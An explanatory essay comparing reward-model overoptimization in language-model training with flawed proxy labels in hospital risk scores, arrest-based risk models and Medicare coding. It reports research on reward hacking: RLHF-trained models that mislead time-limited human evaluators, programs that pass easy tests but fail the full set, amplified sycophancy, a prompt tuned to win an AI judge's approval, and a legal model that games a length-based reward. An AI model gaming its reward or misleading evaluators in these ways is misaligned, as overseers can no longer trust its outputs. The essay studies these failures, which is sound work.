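In reinforcement learning, developers often add a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward in proportion to how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like early stopping. The policy settled at a smaller KL divergence, but at any given KL divergence the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. The proxy reward was higher with it, which widened the gap between the two rewards. They warn that the result may depend on their training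 settings. If it holds generally, a KL penalty protects against overoptimization only when the developer sets it to stop the policy near the peak of the gold reward, which requires knowing roughly where that peak is.

### How much optimization do the data support?

Gao and colleagues had no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons used to train a proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one and test it with more recent models. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward reached as n increased.

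This peak gain grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a formula with √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak across ten dataset sizes. A formula with log M explained almost as much, 99.0%, while formulas with √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%.

√(log M) grows extremely slowly, from 2.53 at 600 comparisons to 3.55 at 300,000. If the curve continues, doubling the data would add about a tenth as much as that 500-fold increase did, and gaining the full amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons in total.

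The theory behind the formula treats optimization as picking the best item from a random sample. Suppose that the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m draws is then about σ√(2 log m) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and if a fraction p of them are relevant to a new prompt, then even perfect use of the labels amounts to picking the best of about 2pM answers. The KL divergence sets a similar limit, since moving K nats is roughly like picking from e^K answers. The smaller limit applies:

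gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), further optimization can't raise this ceiling, because the data hold no more information about which answers are good. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the KL budget grow in step with log(pM). By this rule, ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means drawing about ten times as many answers. (Their guarantee of what a proxy can actually achieve is weaker and supports only about half as many extra nats.)

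The rule gives only the change in budget, not the starting budget, because nobody knows p for a real reward model. A developer would still have to find the peak once with a gold measure before using the rule to adjust the budget for a larger dataset. The rule also rests mainly on theory, because the reported fits concern the height of the peak.

That theory is very stylized. It treats the comparisons as information about particular answers and represents everything a reward model generalizes from one prompt to another with a single number, p. It also does not explain why the gold reward falls after the peak. The proxy in its proof makes the best possible use of the data, and optimizing such a proxy too hard neither raises nor lowers the gold reward. Real proxies use the data less well, and their errors cause the fall.

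Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons for every prompt, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The proxy also received only one training update on the smallest dataset, compared with 500 on the largest. The curve therefore mixes the effect of more comparisons with the effects of more varied prompts and longer training.

The slow growth was otherwise fairly robust. It also appeared when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a calculation that approximates ideal reinforcement learning, and when they randomly reversed 33.6% of the labels. But with noisy labels, the formula with log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy, and the data did not distinguish between the two formulas. The researchers did not train a policy or use human preferences.

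### Ensembles

If one reward model's mistakes cause overoptimization, averaging several might help, since most of them would have to overrate an answer for it to score too high. Thomas Coste and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. According to Wang and colleagues, ensembles substantially reduced overoptimization under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues then found that reward models with similar training make some of the same mistakes, which averaging does not remove.

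Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic. If J reward models each have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the error of the average has variance

σ² × (1/J + (1 − 1/J) × ρ)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, for example, averaging five reward models reduces the variance of the error to 60% of its original value, and adding more models can't reduce it below 50%. In the real panels that Afrin and Shihab measured, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Disagreement among the models doesn't reveal the error they share, so detecting it takes an outside measure. Monteiro Paes and colleagues reach a compatible result for policies trained against an ensemble. As the ensemble grows, the outcome approaches that of training on the average reward, which is good only if the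 average is right.

Afrin and Shihab also ran a small test on grade-school math problems, where the gold measure was a match with the known answer instead of another model's rating. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the reward models chose one. Using the average of five reward models instead of a single one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced how much the score overstated the quality of the chosen answer. The ensemble chose a correct answer for only 10% of the test problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. More elaborate ways of combining the scores were not clearly better at choosing correct answers than a plain average.

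### Direct preference methods

Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), do not use a separate reward model. DPO trains the language model directly to favor the preferred answer in each comparison over the rejected one more strongly than the initial model did. Overoptimization still occurs, even though there is no explicit proxy reward to exploit.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. Instead of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one. This win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. When the settings allowed a large divergence, the win rate often peaked only a quarter of the way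 through the first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, and the largest held up best. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer summaries did not remove the problem.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d, which is essentially their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The evidence that direct methods show the same rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence that they follow any particular equation.

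Rafailov and colleagues also found little relation between the win rate and how accurately the DPO models predicted which answer was preferred. A developer who watched only the training statistics would have missed the decline in win rate.

In the comparison by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, DPO also fell well short of the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) seeks guarantees. It assumes that a true reward generates the preference labels, and aims for a model that does well on that reward while staying close to the initial model.

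### Repeated retraining

A proxy learns from answers that the initial model wrote, so it becomes less reliable as the policy's answers become less like them. Developers can respond by collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest answers, retraining the proxy and optimizing again.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose that there are k rounds, each covering a distance d/k and starting where the previous one stopped, and that a and b stay the same. The final gold reward is then

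R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

Taken literally, this means the peak after k rounds is k times as high as the peak after one. The researchers warned that the result might hold only up to some number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The policy had 410 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled new answers in each round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. When they restarted the policy from the initial model in each later round, the gold reward stayed above its starting level even at high KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

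Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked better than using only the latest comparisons or a sample of fixed size. Averaging the proxies from successive rounds was no better than using the newest one when the proxies were small, but with larger proxies it came close to training on all the comparisons.

Restarting the policy was the safest choice, but it discards the progress of earlier rounds. Continuing from the previous round's policy did worst, although it is closer to what the formula assumes. A policy that had already overoptimized was hard to repair, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Every version the researchers tried still showed some overoptimization after four rounds.

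## Do the two methods detect the same error?

Mostly they don't. If the score, the training label and the gold measure are all on one scale, then

score − gold measure = (score − training label) + (training label − gold measure)

Learning error is the gap between the score and the label, and label error is the gap between the label and the gold measure. In the hospital audit, the label was cost, and scores matched it closely for both Black and White patients, so almost all of the disparity came from label error.

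In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward model produced the labels. This rules out label error, so any shortfall in the gold reward is learning error.

### What if the model were perfect?

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides the making of a risk score into measurement and prediction. In the measurement step, developers choose a recorded quantity to stand for what they care about, often without noticing that they have made a choice. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict that quantity. Held-out data can test the prediction step because it includes the same quantity, but it can't test the measurement step because nobody recorded what the developers care about.

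Guerdan and colleagues suggest examining the measurement step with the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment that Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues used when studying a screening tool for reports of child abuse. The test is to assume that a model predicts its label perfectly and then consider which concerns remain. Nearly all remain for the hospital's score, since a perfect forecast of cost would still rank Black patients too low. None remain for the gold reward experiment, because the proxy and the gold reward would rank every pair of answers the same way. For a real chatbot, a perfect imitation of the raters would reproduce all their mistakes.

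Guerdan and colleagues call the mismatch between cost and need "outcome measurement error". It is one of five ways a label can mislead. The other four arise when past decisions affect the outcomes on record. Joining a care program can raise a patient's costs while improving their health (an intervention effect). Courts have rearrest records only for defendants whom judges released (selective labels), and judges didn't release people at random (selection bias). A factor missing from the data may have influenced both the decision and the outcome (confounding).

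These four problems don't arise for human ratings, such as judgments of whether a comment is toxic, because the rating doesn't change the comment. The same reasoning applies when a rater compares two chatbot answers. So outcome measurement error is the main fault that hospital labels and preference labels share, and the gold reward design removes it.

Researchers often simplify by treating the recorded label as equivalent to the target. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and found that 66 did this.

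### A model with two groups

The earlier hospital calculation, which gave a gap in illness of d / b, assumed a perfect model of cost. A slightly more complex example shows what happens as an imperfect model improves.

In a hypothetical population, half the patients are in group A and half are in group B, and need has the same distribution in both groups. Need is the number of chronic conditions a patient has, and cost is in units of the average bill for one condition. Cost equals need in group A but need minus 1 in group B, because patients in group B get less care for the same illnesses.

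Developers train a model to predict cost from health records. The variance in need that the records leave unexplained is 2 if they are sparse and 1 if they are rich. The model's other inputs may or may not reveal a patient's group. Even without race as an input, an address or a history of low bills can reveal it. The errors in the table are average squared differences.

| Model of cost | Error against cost | Error against need | Extra need in group B at equal scores |
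|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse records, group hidden | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Sparse records, group revealed | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1 |
| Rich records, group revealed | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1 |
| Perfect prediction of cost | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

Once the inputs reveal the group, better health records reduce the cost model's errors against both cost and need, because cost and need mostly move together in this example. But the error against need never falls below the label error of 0.50, and the difference between the groups stays at 1.

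Without the gap of 1, the example would resemble the gold reward design, and both errors would fall to zero together. The finding that larger proxies and more comparisons raise the gold reward therefore shows that they reduce learning error, but not that they would bring a real chatbot closer to what people want.

In the first two rows of the table, revealing the group improves the prediction of cost but worsens the prediction of need and creates a disparity.

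### When an extra predictor does harm

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove when this happens. Suppose that a model predicts a proxy label from some inputs X, and that developers consider adding another input, Z. The change in the model's mean squared error against the true outcome is

error with Z − error without Z = G − 2C

G, which is never negative, is the amount by which adding Z reduces the error against the label. C is the average covariance between the new prediction and the true outcome among people with the same X. If C is zero or negative, adding Z increases the error against the true outcome, and the increase grows with G. In the two-group example, G is 0.25 and C is 0, because group membership gives no further information about need once the health records are known. The error against need therefore rises by 0.25, from 2.25 to 2.50.

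Consider the case of a single extra input, Z, with a linear effect. Among people who are alike on X, one more unit of Z goes with an increase of c in the label and b in the true outcome. The formula then implies that adding Z does harm if b is less than half of c. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues emphasize the clearest case, in which b is zero or has the opposite sign to c.

Their main example of opposite signs is plausible. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. If the neighborhood itself has little effect on behavior, that person has probably committed fewer offenses, since it takes fewer to build up the same record where there are more police. That person is also more likely to be arrested again. A model given the neighborhood as an input will correctly raise its forecast of arrest, but the forecast will mislead anyone who reads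 it as a risk of crime.

The size of the effect follows from the equations in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' appendix, where every variable has a variance of 1. If the neighborhood has no effect on behavior and the other links in the model have a strength of 0.4, then among people with equal arrest records, policing has a covariance of +0.31 with future arrests and −0.06 with future offending.

They then trained two models on real felony arrests, using age and the number of past arrests, and gave one of them an indicator for arrests in heavily policed areas. When they simulated reoffending, the model with the indicator did worse if, among people of the same age and record, those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend, and better if they were sufficiently more likely to. The arrest data alone can't show which is true.

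The hospital case is easier to check because it has a gold measure. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the data released with Obermeyer and colleagues' audit, which are synthetic records built to resemble the real ones. They trained two models to predict future cost. One used all 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. They then tested whether each model could find patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

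The smaller model used the same flawed label, but it found more of these patients at every program size tested, and it also enrolled more Black patients. A hospital without a better label could therefore still improve its selection by removing inputs that predict spending but carry little information about illness.

The comparison somewhat favors the smaller model, because a model given only health data will tend to predict a count of diseases well. Removing inputs is also only a partial fix, since diagnoses depend on access to care and health records can therefore still contain some information about the group. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest that hospitals that can get the true outcome for even a small sample of patients use it to decide which inputs to keep.

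### Approval and correctness

Researchers looking for label error in a language model need a task with known right answers, so that they can compare what people approve of with what is correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses two such tasks.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by picking one of two options and arguing for it. Three to five people with no time limit had established the correct option. In the second task, a model of similar size wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

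The researchers trained the models by reinforcement learning with three different rewards:

- For the questions, one reward model imitated people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit.
- Another reward model for the questions learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two answers.
- For programming, the reward was simply whether the program passed the two easiest unit tests. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. This crude reward correlated with human judgments at 0.59, nearly as well as two people's judgments correlated with each other (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49).

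Evaluators judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. These time limits did not apply to the people whose judgments trained the reward models.

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, but the evaluators approved of the outputs more often and made more mistakes. The last column of the table covers only outputs that were wrong both before and after training.

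| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Measuring both human approval and correctness helps to locate the error. If a reward model's only fault were that it imitated people badly, there would be no obvious reason for training against it to raise approval from real people. If approval rises but correctness does not, that suggests people and the reward model share a weakness.

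The programming experiment is the clearest case, and its design is nearly the reverse of the gold reward design. It had no learned reward model, so the score had no learning error and the whole gap was between two easy tests and the full set. In one example, a program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The program from before training failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

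As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, which is equivalent to retraining the hospital's model on illness counts. This did raise correctness, and these models misled evaluators far less.

The results for the question task are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of the evidence to major bugs. The training code cut passages off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, so the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer. The reward models received no passage and could score an argument only on how persuasive it sounded.

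Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena experiment with the full passages, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning. Correctness then rose along with the proxy reward. When they deliberately removed the text again, correctness fell a good deal, but the proxy reward and correctness still didn't move in opposite directions during training. The original result therefore seems to have depended on other parts of the older setup too. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations.

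The original researchers replied that developers often truncate text, and that withholding the passage imitated people with no time to check a long document. The disagreement is partly about which error the experiment contained. The error is in the learned score if the raters could check the passage and the reward model couldn't, but it is in the labels if the missing passage stands in for raters who skim.

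Truncation affected the programming experiment less, cutting off the problem description in roughly 30% of cases, and even the critics would be somewhat surprised if the bugs explained most of the effect. On the evidence so far, this experiment is a reasonable demonstration of label error in a language model, while the other two are weak.

### Raters' mistakes and reward models' mistakes

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) mathematically traces sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when it is false, from the raters to the chatbot. Optimization can only amplify a preference for agreement that is already in the learned reward. If raters favor answers that agree with the user, a reward model that fits their choices well will give those answers higher rewards.

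Suppose raters treat an answer of quality q as if its quality were q + g when it agrees with the user, and q when it doesn't. With enough comparisons, a flexible reward model will learn the bonus g along with q, just as the cost model in the two-group example kept the gap of 1.

Shapira and colleagues show that light optimization makes a chatbot more sycophantic if, among its original answers to users with false beliefs, those that agree have a higher average reward than those that correct the user. They measured this difference across several models and datasets and found that rewards favoring agreement were common. They contrast reward models with unit tests and proof checkers. If a test or proof checker favored agreement, that would mean someone had specified it wrongly, whereas a reward model that favors agreement may accurately reflect what raters like.

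There is evidence that raters have such preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects studies in which human judgments favored longer answers and answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that attempts to remove the preference for length made reward models less accurate at predicting human choices. We should expect this if the labels contain the bias, because hiding the group in the two-group example also made the prediction of cost worse and the prediction of need better. But we would see the same result if people sometimes wanted a long answer for good reasons, and we can't distinguish between these explanations using preference data alone.

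Some of a reward model's biases don't come from its raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared models' preferences with people's on answers that differed in features of style. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so people on the whole slightly disliked what the models rewarded. This was mainly a learning error, because the models had exaggerated quirks in their training data, and comparing the models with a new panel of people was enough to find it.

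### Random noise and systematic gaps

One could object that overoptimization researchers have already studied label error, because several of them deliberately corrupted their labels. Aouad and colleagues reversed about a third of theirs. Thomas Coste and colleagues corrupted 25% of the labels in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), and 35% in a further test. Averaging several reward models still helped at both levels.

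These experiments make learning harder and more realistic, but they don't introduce the kind of label error that matters for the hospital. If each label has a 35% chance of being reversed at random, the better answer still wins 65% of the time, so enough labels will show which answer is better.

Raters might instead all choose the worse answer in the same 35% of pairs, perhaps because it is longer. With one label per pair, both datasets are 65% accurate. The table shows how often the majority is right as more raters label each pair.

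| Raters per pair | Random reversals | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 25 | 94% | 65% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 65% |

Developers rarely collect 101 labels for one pair, but a reward model does something comparable when it pools what it learns from many similar pairs. Random reversals tend to cancel out, but shared mistakes form a pattern that a good model will learn.

Raters who work independently may still share an error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose judgment shifts under stressful working conditions. Shifts in all directions behave like ordinary noise, but if most raters shift the same way for a long period, averaging doesn't remove the effect, even when no rater influences another. When raters' shifts are also correlated, each additional label adds less information than it appears to. The paper proposes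 an audit but doesn't measure whether such shifts occur in preference data.

A developer can't tell from an overall error rate which column of the table applies. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of the 321,600 human labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers, are noisy. It adds that noise in preference data typically depends on the example, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Reversing labels with the same probability on every example is therefore a poor imitation of real raters. The errors still may not be systematic, since raters can split evenly on a hard question.

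Researchers could add label error to the gold reward design by giving a fixed bonus to the longer answer, or to the one that agrees with the user, before the gold reward model labels each pair. They would then train the proxy on those labels as usual and track the gold reward without the bonus. Gao and colleagues ran the version of this experiment with no bonus. With a positive bonus, more comparisons should bring the proxy closer to the biased labels, and any shortfall in the gold reward that remained as the data grew would measure the label error.

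## What changes when a score is optimized rather than used once to rank people?

The hospital applied its risk score to a fixed list of patients, and the ranking didn't change how ill any of them were. Developers who optimize a chatbot against a reward model use its score to change what the chatbot writes. A hospital usually loses part of the benefit it hoped for if its score is flawed, but optimizing against a flawed reward model can make a chatbot worse than it was at the start.

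### Choosing the top 3%

KL divergence measures selecting people by score and optimizing a score on the same scale. When a hospital picks the top 3% of patients by score, each of them is about 33 times (1/0.03) as likely to get a place as in a random draw. The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of that factor, about 3.5 nats. Best-of-n sampling reaches the same KL divergence when it picks the highest-scoring of about 90 answers.

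Obermeyer and colleagues do not report what this much selection achieved, but it can be calculated from their published tables. The top 3% of patients by predicted cost had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, and the top 3% by predicted illness had 14.8%. A random 3% of patients would have had about 3%. Selecting by predicted cost therefore achieved 64% of the gain over chance that selecting by predicted illness did (7.5 of 11.8 percentage points), so using the cost label reduced the benefit but came nowhere near reversing it.

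Switching from the illness label to the cost label cuts the number of places for Black patients by 47% and raises the number for White patients by 17%.

Another published table covers a stricter cutoff, the top 1.3%, or about 4.3 nats. The table below gives each selected group's costs and chronic conditions as multiples of those in a random group of the same size.

| Training label | Patients selected | Costs | Chronic conditions |
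|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | Top 3% | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Total costs | Top 1.3% | 7.7 | 3.6 |
| Active chronic conditions | Top 3% | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Active chronic conditions | Top 1.3% | 5.2 | 5.8 |

With the cost label, patients selected by the stricter cutoff cost 40% more than those selected by the looser one but are hardly any sicker. This resembles the flat part of an overoptimization curve. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, but the leveling off is plausible because a single illness can produce a very large bill.

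A hospital can't select much more strongly than this. Even choosing one patient out of all 49,618 would be only 10.8 nats. All the patients are on record, so an auditor can compare the score with the illness count at every score level before anyone acts on the score.

Best-of-n is similar to ranking people once, because it chooses among answers that the initial model would write anyway. Reinforcement learning can move the model well beyond those answers. In the experiment by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, the gold reward fell below its starting level at a KL divergence of about 200 nats from the initial model. Getting that far by selecting from the initial model's own answers would mean keeping about one in 10^87, so the optimized chatbot can write things that no rater has compared.

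### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four kinds:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone.
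- Extremal: optimization moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to prefer length, and the chatbot then writes answers longer than any for which this was true.
- Causal: the optimizer's own action breaks the relationship. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
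- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the proxy.

Ranking a fixed list of patients once is unlikely to produce causal or adversarial Goodhart effects, because these require someone to change the patients or their records. Extremal effects are possible among the very highest scores, as the flat column of chronic conditions suggests. But even at the stricter cutoff, patients had 3.6 times as many chronic conditions as average.

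### Why ordinary noise never reverses the gain

Suppose that an answer's proxy reward P is its gold reward X plus independent noise Z, and that all three average zero. If X and Z are normally distributed, the expected gold reward of an answer with proxy reward p is

E[X | P = p] = p × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, the expected gold reward is half the proxy reward, so an answer with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected gold reward of 2. More noise makes this fraction smaller, but it is always positive. A higher proxy reward therefore always means a higher expected gold reward, though the expected gold reward rises by less than the proxy reward.

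*Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. The correction fixes the forecast but doesn't change which answer scores highest, because it shrinks every score by the same fraction.

Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, which ordinary noise can't fully explain. They expect extremal effects to be mainly responsible. In their formulas for the gold reward, they connect regressional effects with the constant a, which sets the early rise, and extremal effects with b, which sets the later decline. On this reading, larger reward models have a smaller b because they are more robust on unfamiliar answers. This reading also implies that repeated retraining would leave the regressional loss in place, because in their formula retraining reduces only the loss from b.

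El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing a proxy too hard is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form holds depends on how often the gap between proxy and goal is very large (the tail of its distribution).

An invented example shows why. Quality has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and a developer keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. The table gives the average quality of the chosen answer for three reward models:

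- "Normal noise" has errors that vary as much as quality does.
- "Random glitch" is exactly right, except that one answer in 1,000, good or bad, gets a random score above all normal scores.
- "Glitch on bad answers" has the same fault, but only on answers two standard deviations below average.

| Answers drawn (n) | Normal noise | Random glitch | Glitch on bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
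| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 | −2.0 |

The two reward models with glitches are better than the noisy one up to 100 answers and much worse at 10,000. A developer who tested either model with a glitch on 100 random answers would miss the glitch nine times out of ten.

The random glitch removes the gain but never lowers quality below where it started. Errors that are independent of quality can't make selection worse than a random choice, because a better answer is always at least as likely to win as a worse one. The chosen answers can be worse than average only if the errors favor bad answers. In the hospital, the errors depended on race, which was related to need, but within each group sicker patients still cost more, and that was enough to keep the selection well above chance.

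### A model with five answers

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) works through a case small enough to calculate exactly, in which a model can give only five answers and two proxies misjudge them in different ways.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
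| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A is nearly right about the three common answers and overrates the two rare ones. To imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, Wahi multiplies each answer's probability by exp(λ × proxy reward), rescales the probabilities to add up to one, and raises λ from 0 to 20. The average true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 as probability moves from answer a to answer c, then falls to 0.40 as probability moves on to d and e. Over the full range of λ, the average proxy reward rises from 0.30 to 0.92.

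With best-of-n, the true reward peaks at 0.68 and ends near 0.10. By Wahi's numbers, the peak comes at eight answers, and at 90 answers the true reward is 0.30, slightly below where it started. The hospital's flawed cost label still kept 64% of the benefit at that same amount of selection. A developer therefore can't tell from KL divergence alone how much optimization is safe, because the damage depends on which answers the proxy overrates.

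Proxy B is a clearer example of this. It overrates answer a, which is worthless and already makes up half of the output. Because this large error is on a common answer rather than in an extreme region, the true reward falls from the start. Drawing just two answers cuts it from 0.31 to 0.18.

The example involves no language model, but Wahi also describes an automated revision to a prompt in a production system. The revision raised an AI judge's approval rate for the system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

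### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. The researchers tracked correctness separately, scoring +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for no answer.

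During training, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Even though the true reward barely changed, the share of 320 new questions that the model answered correctly fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, because it gave a usable answer to only 10.9% of them, compared with 90.0% before training.

The scoring rule hides this collapse. Before training, the model was right on 50% of the new questions and wrong on 40%, for an average score of +0.10. Afterward it was right on about 7% and wrong on about 4%, which averages about +0.035. If a gold measure scores an unanswered question no lower than the average for a coin flip, it will hardly change when a model near chance stops answering.

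Truncation may explain the missing answers. The prompt told the model to put its answer last, and the researchers cut every response off at 256 tokens. The proxy rewarded length beyond that limit, so responses grew to fill the available space and the final line often didn't fit. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish this from a learned tendency to avoid committing to an answer. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, but it gave only about 35 answers. The experiment also used a single training run, so it is better evidence that a flat gold reward can hide a failure than of how often such failures happen.

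The researchers had also built a warning score for responses that looked lawyerly regardless of correctness. It depended almost entirely on length, so training pushed it to its maximum for right and wrong answers alike, and it no longer distinguished them. They conclude that a measure used to monitor optimization must not share features with the score being optimized.

### Diagnoses as a target in Medicare Advantage

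An auditor who finds a bad label will usually recommend retraining the model on the gold measure. Decisions then depend on that measure, and people may have reasons to alter its values. Recorded diagnoses in Medicare, the US federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, have provided a national test of this.

In 2025, 55% of eligible Medicare beneficiaries were in Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private plans a set amount per member. The payment rises with a risk score based on the member's demographics and the diagnoses the plan submits. The government aims to pay more for sicker people, so it uses the diagnoses as its measure of illness.

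MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), an annual report from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives an example using 2022 rates. A plan would have received $8,010 a year for an 80-year-old man with diabetes, or $11,630 if it also recorded vascular disease. Traditional Medicare pays doctors mostly by procedure, which gives them little reason to record every diagnosis.

Geruso and Layton (2020) found in *Upcoding* that members of private plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have under traditional Medicare. According to MedPAC, their study showed scores rising about 6% faster than in traditional Medicare in the first year after people joined a private plan, and about 2% faster in the second. Changing insurers is unlikely to worsen people's health that quickly.

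MedPAC estimates that this difference, called coding intensity, was about 14% in 2024 and will be about 10% in 2026. The government cuts all private plans' scores by 5.9% to compensate, the minimum the law requires. That leaves them about 4% too high, at a cost of $22 billion in 2026. (MedPAC puts total excess payments at $76 billion, but most of that comes from plans attracting people who cost less than their risk scores predict.)

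These estimates are disputed. MedPAC assumes that people of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status are equally ill on average in both parts of Medicare, and attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. *Before You Read MedPAC's March Report* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare, which puts coding intensity at only 1.5% to 2%. MedPAC lists several recent studies that used other methods and arrived at slightly higher estimates than its own.

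The most direct evidence comes from checking the diagnoses against data that coding can't change. MedPAC describes a 2025 study by Oseran and colleagues, who used laboratory data and medical records. They found that diabetes was more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare, but obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were no more common. However, another study found that the diagnoses plans submitted for payment included obesity 96% more often and moderate kidney disease 56% more often.

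Some of the extra diagnoses are fraudulent, but others are real conditions that doctors in traditional Medicare never wrote down. For an individual patient, the longer list may be more accurate. But the government sets the price of each diagnosis from the records of traditional Medicare, which are less complete, so the prices become inaccurate once plans record more. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this effect is causal, because the payment rule itself changed what a diagnosis indicates. It is also adversarial where plans record diagnoses only to be paid more.

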